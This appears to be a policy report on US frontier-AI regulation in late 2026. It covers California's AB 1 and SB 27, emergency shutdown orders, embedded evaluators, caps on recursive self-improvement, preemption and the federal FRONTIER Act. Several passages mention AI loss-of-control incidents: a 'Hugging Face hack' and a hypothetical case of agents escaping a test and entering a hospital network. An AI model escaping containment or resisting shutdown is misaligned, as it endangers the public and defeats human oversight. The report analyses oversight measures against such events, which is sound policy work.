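Instructions can be treated differently. In 1997, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI does not concede this, so the decision helps the FSU victims only a little. It also suggests that the Texas ban, which requires intent, is more likely to be constitutional than a law that punishes a company for its chatbot's words alone.

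It's also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the Constitution. A widow who is suing OpenAI over the FSU shooting argues that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In 2025, a Florida judge rejected that defense at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Hawaii's attorney general's office still warned legislators in February 2026 that a chatbot bill might be "a content-based law," as Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026) reported. Courts are much more suspicious of such laws, which restrict speech because of what it says.

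Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that overrides conflicting state laws, may protect AI companies less than it has protected social media companies. It generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a social network is usually not liable for a threat that a user posts. But OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers, so it is hard to say that somebody else provided them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the law would not protect material an AI had generated.

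An AI company could reply that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. That argument is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it gives a user personal advice. But if the judge in the FSU case accepts OpenAI's argument about its duty to warn, OpenAI may win without needing Section 230 or the First Amendment.

### Armed robots and printed guns

Some legislators want to regulate machines that carry or make weapons. In Massachusetts, a bill first filed in 2023 would ban making, selling or operating robots or drones with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the military and for police bomb disposal. The robot maker Boston Dynamics supported it. Steptoe's selective tracker, which covers Massachusetts and four other states, listed no ban on armed robots among the AI laws enacted by August 3, 2026.

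Such a ban would cover both robots that a person steers and robots that choose their own targets. This is sensible, because a victim is in the same danger either way, and the police would not have to examine the software to prove a violation. The ban would add less for drones, since federal law already forbids people to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless they have permission.

In early 2026, legislators in California and Washington introduced bills that would require 3D printers to detect and block designs for gun parts, and Governor Hochul proposed a similar rule in New York. The printer or its software would check each design before printing, much as a DNA supplier checks an order.

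The task is harder for a printer. A dangerous virus has a recognizable genetic sequence, while many gun parts are simple shapes that resemble brackets or tubes. A strict filter would block harmless objects, and a loose one would miss a gun part that someone had slightly redesigned or split into pieces. A rule on new sales would also do little to stop the many hobbyists who build their own printers or replace the software. DNA suppliers can ask a customer what an order is for, but no supplier is involved when someone prints a part at home.

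## Which stronger powers are state lawmakers now proposing?

California legislators want the state to place safety evaluators inside AI companies, suspend dangerous models and limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. The two main bills, AB 1 and SB 27, would give officials powers that no enacted state law provides. Both date from December 7, 2026, and neither has had a vote. Most other states have done much less, and one Illinois bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits over mass harm.

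### The governor's order and the November report

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a way to shut down their models. On September 18, 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, he issued an executive order asking for advice on how to require one. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency two months to consult experts and recommend changes to the law.

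The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four ideas for the agency to consider:

- placing an independent verification organization inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits
- having such an organization check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outside checks that it works
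- counting a loss of control like the Hugging Face hack as a critical safety incident

A governor can direct state agencies, but usually only the Legislature can impose duties like these on private companies. The order's direct effect was to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, the two new laws on AI auditors. The criteria for choosing SB 813's verification organizations are due by May 1, 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

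The agency published its recommendations on November 18, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state write baseline safety standards for all AI companies and have independent organizations test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

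State standards would fix a basic weakness of SB 53, which lets each company choose its own tests. The state could require every company to run a serious test for weapons capability with the model's filters turned off. But a standard precise enough to enforce may be out of date within a year, so officials would need the power to revise it quickly.

The report also recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this recommendation a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The governor's office describes it as a power to set a cap, which would let officials decide how much self-improvement to allow.

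Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation that month. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use the powers he already had.

### What AB 1 would change

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is the author of AB 1, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, which improves its chances of passing. The table draws on Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and takes the computing threshold from Mowshowitz.

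| | SB 53 today | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Report when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
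| Outside evaluators | None required | The state assigns them to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES can issue them |

Performing 10^25 operations on the hypothetical chips described earlier would cost about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of reaching the present threshold. The new threshold would cover many efficient models that SB 53 misses, but it would still miss most specialized biology tools, including the earlier hypothetical example, which used about a quarter as much computing.

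The test for a large developer would also usefully change, because it would be based on spending on "frontier AI" research instead of revenue. A well-funded startup with few sales would count as large, while a retailer with $10 billion in sales that spent $20 million training one model would not. Such spending is harder to verify than revenue, though, and a company near the limit could try to move costs into another category.

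AB 1 would make developers assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. Newsweek reports that developers would also have to address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face hack is the best argument for requiring an assessment before internal use, since one of the models involved was unreleased. An assessment just before release comes too late if a model causes harm during internal use.

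A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices takes eight weeks, but developers may alter an internal model every few days. The rule will have to specify which changes need a new assessment. If it requires a full assessment after every change, companies will probably choose the quickest test they can defend.

The bill would require faster reports of losses of control like those of summer 2026, which SB 53 may not cover. Hospitals and power companies can protect themselves only if somebody warns them, so an hour's delay could matter. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and in the first hour it will know very little and its best engineers will be busy trying to stop the incident. A phone call with a few facts should be enough at that stage, with details to follow.

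### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1's most unusual provision would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). These are outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

Suppose the San Francisco company from earlier plans to test how well its new model can hack with the filters turned off. An ordinary auditor might read about the test months later, but an embedded evaluator could ask beforehand whether the closed environment has any route to the internet, and could read the logs while the test runs. An embedded evaluator might have pressed OpenAI to investigate the irregularities the company noticed before the Hugging Face hack, although OpenAI's own staff could have done that too.

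Two companies have already voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organizations that each work within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

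These arrangements are generous, but neither company has to continue them. A developer that picks its own evaluators can also avoid the most critical ones. Under AB 1, the state would choose the evaluators, and large developers that have never offered access would have to provide it. Having the state choose would also improve on the yearly audit in Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor. To protect the evaluators' independence, the state could collect a fee from developers and pay the evaluators itself.

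Finding enough qualified people will be hard. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If seven developers each needed six evaluators, California would have to find 42 people who understand frontier models, have no financial interest in the companies and will work for much less than the companies pay. It could leave posts empty or accept people who can't follow the work.

Companies will also worry about secrecy, because an evaluator might see unreleased models, security flaws and the results of weapons tests, and each extra person with access is another target for spies. Background checks and a rule that evaluators work only on company machines would reduce this risk. So would giving the weapons results to only one or two evaluators with the right background. Evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may also start to see problems as the company does. Bank regulators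 rotate their resident examiners partly for this reason, and California could do the same.

Private evaluators also generally lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear or chemical weapon would work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because governments have expertise and sensitive data that others don't. In the United States, the federal government holds most of that knowledge. Even Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory in California, belongs to the federal government, so California's evaluators would need federal help to test for these weapons properly.

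### How an emergency order could work

Newsweek reports that AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, officials could use the orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

Imagine that the San Francisco company discovers at nine on a Monday morning that its agents have escaped a test and are inside a hospital's computer network. Lives are at risk, so the company has until ten to tell an authority. Cal OES speaks to the company and its embedded evaluator, and orders the company to hand over its logs and a list of the systems the agents have reached. If the agents are still running, it also orders the company to stop them and suspend the test.

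By the afternoon, officials must decide whether to go further. If the agents escaped because of a badly built test environment, suspending that kind of test should be enough. If the same model is on sale and customers' agents could also escape, officials might suspend some of its functions, such as unsupervised use of the internet. Withdrawing the whole model from every customer would be the last step.

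The link to a critical safety incident is an important limit on this power. Officials could not suspend a model because they disliked its political answers, for example. But Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high," which could mean before any incident. Legislators should specify in the text whether officials can act that early. If a test showed that a model on sale could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, officials should not have to wait for an attack, but they should have to meet a higher standard of evidence to act before one.

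A company that objects could ask a court for a writ of mandate, which orders an agency to correct an unlawful act. This is the usual way to challenge an agency's decision in California. The company would also ask the judge to pause the suspension during the case. The judge would consider whether Cal OES had followed the law, whether the evidence supported its decision and what might happen if the model went back into use.

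The US Constitution usually entitles a company to a hearing before the state takes its property or stops its business. In a real emergency, officials can act first if they provide a hearing soon afterward. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled food from a cold-storage company without a hearing first. The danger of an AI model is harder for a judge to recognize than spoiled food. The judge may have to rely on Cal OES's experts to understand it, so a quick review by other experts is especially important.

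The company might also argue that the order restricts free speech, or that California can't halt training on computers in Texas. The state would have a stronger case for controlling what the company sells to Californians than what it does in a data center elsewhere.

A mistaken shutdown would cost a company that earned $20 billion a year from one model about $55 million a day, and its customers could lose more. Suppose ten shutdowns cost $500 million each, or $5 billion in total, and only one of them prevents a disaster. The power is worth having if that disaster would have cost $50 billion, but not if it would have cost $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53. AB 1 should therefore make each order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it, and require officials to suspend only as much of a system as is needed to remove the danger.

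Companies can already switch off their own models, and most would in an obvious emergency. The state's power matters when a company hesitates because of the cost or disagrees that there is an emergency. The state cannot use it to stop an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It would also have been little use during the Hugging Face hack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it, although the state could afterward have stopped OpenAI from running similar tests until it understood what had happened.

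Moses says AI companies tend to oppose letting the government shut down their models, but expects some version of this power to pass. Cal OES's ability to use it well is more doubtful. The office mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and one of its officials said in August that the Hugging Face hack was too minor to report under SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could give the office some technical staff.

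A proposed ballot initiative would instead have created an independent California AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). A commission could hire specialists and concentrate on AI, but it would take time to build, while Cal OES already has people on duty at night.

### SB 27 and the pace of AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a much more radical bill. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it to slow AI development when companies' ability to build powerful models outpaces their ability to make them safe. Attorney General Bonta and Becker spoke of "speed limits" for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

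Companies already use AI for much of their own research. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code added to its codebase and lead 26% of its AI research and development work. The paper also says METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. If this continues, a developer could finish its next model before anyone has properly tested whether the last one helps people make weapons.

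The bill would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Outsiders would verify the reports. This seems the easiest part of the bill to defend, because without such figures officials can't judge whether research is accelerating. Rivals could also learn a lot from the figures, so the public version of the reports may have to give only broad shares.

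The strictest rules would apply to "very large" developers. These are companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The paper describes two ways the bill would slow these companies down.

First, only a certain percentage of a company's computing could go to frontier research, which includes training models, running experiments and using AI agents as researchers. If the limit were 50%, a company with a million chips could use 500,000 for research. If it bought 500,000 more chips to serve customers, its research allowance would rise to 750,000, so its research could grow by half. A rival with only 200,000 chips could use only 100,000. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon has mixed feelings about SB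 27 because of these percentage limits.

A cap on total computing would control the pace more directly, but it would become outdated as researchers learned to do more with each chip. Mowshowitz says the bill also allows limits on how fast and how far capabilities can advance, which officials could adjust over time. Such limits would need a good measure of capability, and companies don't yet agree on one even for cyberattacks.

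Second, a company would have to wait before using a new model to automate its research. During the wait, it could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. If the wait were 60 days and the company finished training on May 1, its researchers could use the model from June 30. But the wait would restart whenever the company changed the model's weights, so a correction on June 15 would delay them until August 14.

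This would give evaluators a predictable period to look for problems before the model was used to help build another model. It would also discourage a company from making small safety fixes during that period, because each fix would restart it. The bill should exempt changes that an evaluator confirms only make a model safer.

SB 27 would also let Cal OES set a minimum share of computing power that companies must use to reduce risk. Competition pushes companies to neglect this work, and a minimum that applied to all of them would reduce that pressure. It would be hard to decide what counts, because training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more valuable. A company could meet a 10% minimum by relabeling work it was already doing.

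Opponents of slowing AI companies usually object that others will catch up. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only a few months behind. A 60-day delay could use up a good part of that lead, and California could do little to slow a foreign laboratory. Supporters can reply that AI research that nobody understands is dangerous wherever it happens, and that the leading companies are most likely to reach full self-improvement first. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would gain time for a more durable slowdown. They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, while it worked on the bill.

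Companies might also leave the state. Moving its head office to Texas would not help a company much if it still wanted to sell to California's 39 million people, because SB 53 has no exception for developers based elsewhere. But if its researchers and records moved too, inspections would be harder for California officials. The state would also lose tax revenue from some of its richest companies and employees. Companies have more reason to leave over SB 27 than over AB 1, because limits on research could make them lose their lead over rivals, while a few evaluators would be only a small burden.

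SB 27's pacing rules would start on April 1, 2027, but a California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. To take effect sooner, a bill usually needs an urgency clause, which requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 53 received 29 votes in the Senate, but it required far less of companies.

Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, quotes support from two OpenAI employees and from Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes Google will back them. These are personal views, and the companies may take a different position once committees start negotiating the details. A draft bill in Congress could block parts of both state bills.

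### A moratorium and criminal penalties

Two Senate bills introduced on the same day overlap with these proposals. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and SB 13 appears to build on AB 1, according to Mowshowitz. Both seem to be part of the package that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes, which combines a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns.

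A moratorium is simpler because officials would not have to choose the right percentage of computing or number of days. But they would still have to define self-improving AI. A model that writes 80% of a company's code under human direction is not designing its own successor, but it could come close through a series of small steps. A broad definition would stop a lot of ordinary programming, and a narrow one would let a company avoid the moratorium by having one person approve whatever the model proposed.

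Another of the day's bills would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Executives may take the threat of prison more seriously than a $1 million fine. But criminal liability could undermine AB 1's reporting rule, because an engineer who reported an escape within the hour might be confessing to a crime. Legislators could avoid this by protecting people who report promptly and honestly and reserving criminal penalties for those who recklessly ignore warnings or hide what happened.

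### What other states have tried

Utah's HB 286, by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. Including child safety made political sense because the subject has support in both parties, but it was not enough to overcome the White House's opposition in a short session. Illinois' HB 4705 took a similar approach, but legislators chose SB 315, which deals only with frontier safety and adds an outside audit.

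Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, proposed yearly audits before Illinois did. Her HB 4668, introduced in June 2025, would require large developers to publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor to check whether they follow it. The bill has not become law, and it will expire when Michigan's two-year session ends this month unless legislators act. The audit requirement alone probably does not explain the delay, since the Illinois House passed its own with no votes against.

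Connecticut passed SB 5 by asking less of frontier developers. Like California's law, the bill protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require developers to publish a framework. The law costs companies almost nothing unless they punish an employee for reporting. It also has limited value to the state, because employees can't show that a company broke its framework if the company never had to publish one.

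None of these bills would let officials suspend a model, so California's proposals are the first real test of whether a state will accept that much responsibility. If AB 1 passes, other legislatures could copy it, as New York and Illinois copied SB 53. A small state would struggle to find its own evaluators, though, and would do better to accept reports from California's evaluators.

### Who should pay after a catastrophe?

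Legislators could also rely on lawsuits, because a developer that expects to pay for harm its model helps cause has a reason to prevent that harm without any official telling it how. Illinois' SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would have reduced this incentive for the worst harms. It would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for a "critical harm," such as an attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, if the developer had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

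The case for a liability shield is that one lawsuit over an epidemic could bankrupt a company that had taken every sensible precaution, so companies might withhold useful products or hide what they know about the risks. A shield granted only to companies that publish safety reports would also reward openness.

But SB 3444 would have protected developers that were merely careless. If a chatbot helped a man seriously injure 90 people with a toxin, the victims could sue its developer for negligence, but if he injured 120, they could not, as long as the developer had published its reports. It makes no sense for a company's responsibility to disappear as the number of victims grows. Legislators passed SB 315 in May without this protection.

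A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, which did not pass, would have made developers pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI, even if the developers had been careful. Under this rule, called strict liability, victims don't have to prove what a company did wrong inside its own laboratory. Even strict liability would give a company too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage. States could require insurance, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

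California's SB 813 takes a more moderate position on lawsuits. If a company undergoes a voluntary audit and someone later sues it over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses puts it. The developer can use a good audit in its defense, but a victim can still try to show that the auditor missed something. The same rule would suit reports by AB 1's evaluators, as long as a company could not use a favorable report to excuse a danger it had hidden from the evaluators.

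## How do state rules fit with federal policy, and can Washington override them?

Congress can override state AI laws but has not done so. President Trump can't override them by executive order, and the federal task force he set up to sue states does not appear to have challenged any of the three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is a more serious threat to them. It would replace most of SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement with federal rules. Those rules would be stricter than the state laws in several ways, but states could not add to them.

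### What the federal government does itself

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. A developer can decline a test, and CAISI can't block a model that does badly.

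Federal testers also have classified knowledge that California's evaluators would lack. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has worked with Anthropic to test the company's models and build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. The White House kept the details confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them. The tests may need to stay secret, but an attacker would learn little from knowing which models the government reviews and what happens after a bad result.

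The White House has also obtained promises from some of the biggest companies. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models for risks including cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

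The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

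On paper, the Accord is quicker than the state laws, since Illinois won't require an outside audit until 2028. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors report to each company's board, and neither the public nor the states have a stated right to see their findings. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six signers.

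California's SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, could still make the Accord partly enforceable. If a company told the public that its auditor had approved its biological safeguards when the auditor had rejected them, California could seek a penalty even though the federal government could not enforce the Accord.

### How federal law overrides state law

Federal law can override a state law in three ways.

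Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. When a statute has such a clause, lawyers argue mostly about what it covers.

Even without such a clause, conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose a federal law required developers to keep a theft of model weights secret for 30 days, and a state required them to announce it within three. No company could do both, so the federal law would override the state rule. If a state deadline is merely shorter than the federal one, a company can usually obey both by meeting the shorter one.

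Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states have no room to add their own rules. In the standard example, the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government had taken over the regulation of radiation safety at nuclear plants. But it upheld a California law that halted construction of new plants, because California's stated concern was the cost of dealing with their waste. A frontier AI law could not easily avoid preemption in the same way, since its whole purpose is safety.

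Federal preemption does not currently threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois act. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so these acts have no such federal law to conflict with, and the federal government has not occupied the field. Courts also usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace a state's police power unless it made that clear, although the Supreme Court has been less willing to do so when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

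An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president's authority to issue one must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and neither lets him repeal a state statute. The law firm Baker Botts makes this point about Trump's litigation task force, which it calls "insufficient to displace state law" by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is slightly too broad, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. But no agency clearly has that power over frontier models.

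### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, directs several agencies to act against state laws.

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in a memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider.

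That list has to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This criterion could easily apply to the frontier laws, since SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A state can generally make a company reveal plain facts about its product, such as the ingredients in food. But in 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on contested questions.

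A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes developers give opinions about which risks are catastrophic. California would reply that it wants technical facts and a description of procedures that the company itself can choose. California's argument seems better, though it is weaker for the parts of a framework in which a company justifies its thresholds.

The order also requires Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some of the remaining funds in a federal program to expand internet access. Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from such states unless they agree not to enforce the laws while they receive the money. A state with no frontier developers might well give up a largely symbolic AI law to keep a $50 million grant. California has more federal money at risk, but its AI law also matters more.

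These conditions also need a legal basis, because Congress controls federal spending and an agency can add a condition only if Congress has allowed it. For the internet program, the order applies the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Even so, a threat can influence a legislature before any court considers it, as the White House's memo did in Utah.

The Federal Communications Commission must also consider adopting a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could directly threaten SB 53, but the commission may lack the authority to adopt one. Congress created it to regulate communications, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful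 answers. The frontier laws don't specify what a model must answer, so the explanation should not affect them.

The order's exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI apply only to the legislation that the president's advisers were to propose to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, and none of them covers laws about weapons or catastrophic risk.

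### The lawsuit in Colorado

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, apparently the first such federal intervention since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer. The case is unrelated to weapons. xAI had sued Colorado on April 9 over a law against "algorithmic discrimination," which covers AI systems that treat people unfairly because of traits such as race or sex. The department argued that the law denies people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

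Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's law was the only one the president's order singled out. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it temporarily. A state may therefore hold off on enforcing a law when the federal government sues, even before a court rules.

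But a victory for xAI on equal protection would have little effect on the frontier laws, which don't mention race or sex or tell companies how to treat different groups. The task force would need another argument to challenge SB 53, and the president's order suggests two, based on interstate commerce and free speech.

### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with this trade even when Congress has not acted, a rule lawyers call the dormant commerce clause. The White House argues that a developer sells one model nationwide, so California's rules affect how a Texas company does business with customers in Ohio. If all fifty states had their own rules, selling a model nationwide could become very expensive.

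The best reply comes from a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat, but the Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. It stressed that the clause mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses.

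SB 53 treats a developer in Seattle the same as one in San Francisco, and several of the companies with the heaviest duties are based in California. A judge can still strike down such a law if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but publishing a framework costs very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The three states' definitions and duties are so similar that one set of procedures can meet most of their requirements.

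The challenge would be stronger against some of the December 2026 bills. The pork law set a condition for selling in California, so the case would give less support to an AB 1 order that stopped a company from training a model in Texas. The state could defend such an order by showing that an escaped model would endanger Californians, but the bill would be safer from challenge if most orders applied to work done in California or products available there.

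Congress can override state AI laws because the Constitution lets it regulate trade between states. But it must do so by regulating companies. The Supreme Court held in a 2018 sports betting case that Congress can't simply order state legislatures not to pass laws. A federal law that replaced state duties for AI developers with its own would easily meet this test. A ban on state AI laws that set no federal rules, like the ten-year one the Senate rejected in 2025, would be easier to challenge in court.

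### Two bills from the same sponsors

The White House published a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the framework and the December order as the basis of the administration's approach to state AI laws. The framework was a recommendation to Congress, so it changed nobody's legal duties.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have to report serious incidents, and to write and follow risk plans before releasing new models. The draft would also give CAISI a firm basis in law and $100 million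 a year from 2027 to 2029.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, labor and civil-society groups also had objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In December, the sponsors still had not formally introduced the bill.

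But they had turned its section on frontier models into a separate bill. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with Trahan and four other co-sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had gone no further by early September. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

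### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53, including the 10^26-operation threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. It also fixes several of the state law's weaknesses.

- A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to each company.
- Developers would have to report stolen model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would clearly qualify.
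- The definition of catastrophic risk would include help with a "cyber weapon," so a model that assisted a human hacker could count.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, against a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

The bill also has stricter audits. Large developers would need a yearly compliance check, much as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization. It would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which Illinois auditors don't have to judge.

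However, the standard for "adequate" safeguards is generous, because they only have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of contributing to an epidemic that cost $1 trillion would pass easily, since the expected loss is $10 billion. Few people would want a company to take that chance for them.

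Under the federal bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after examining the facts again. Someone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. AB 1 would give California a similar power, but the federal bill describes the procedure in much more detail, and a federal order would raise fewer doubts about interstate trade.

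### Which state laws would survive?

Under the FRONTIER Act, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk, undergoing outside audits, and reporting incidents to a government. The clause is narrower than the three-year block in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

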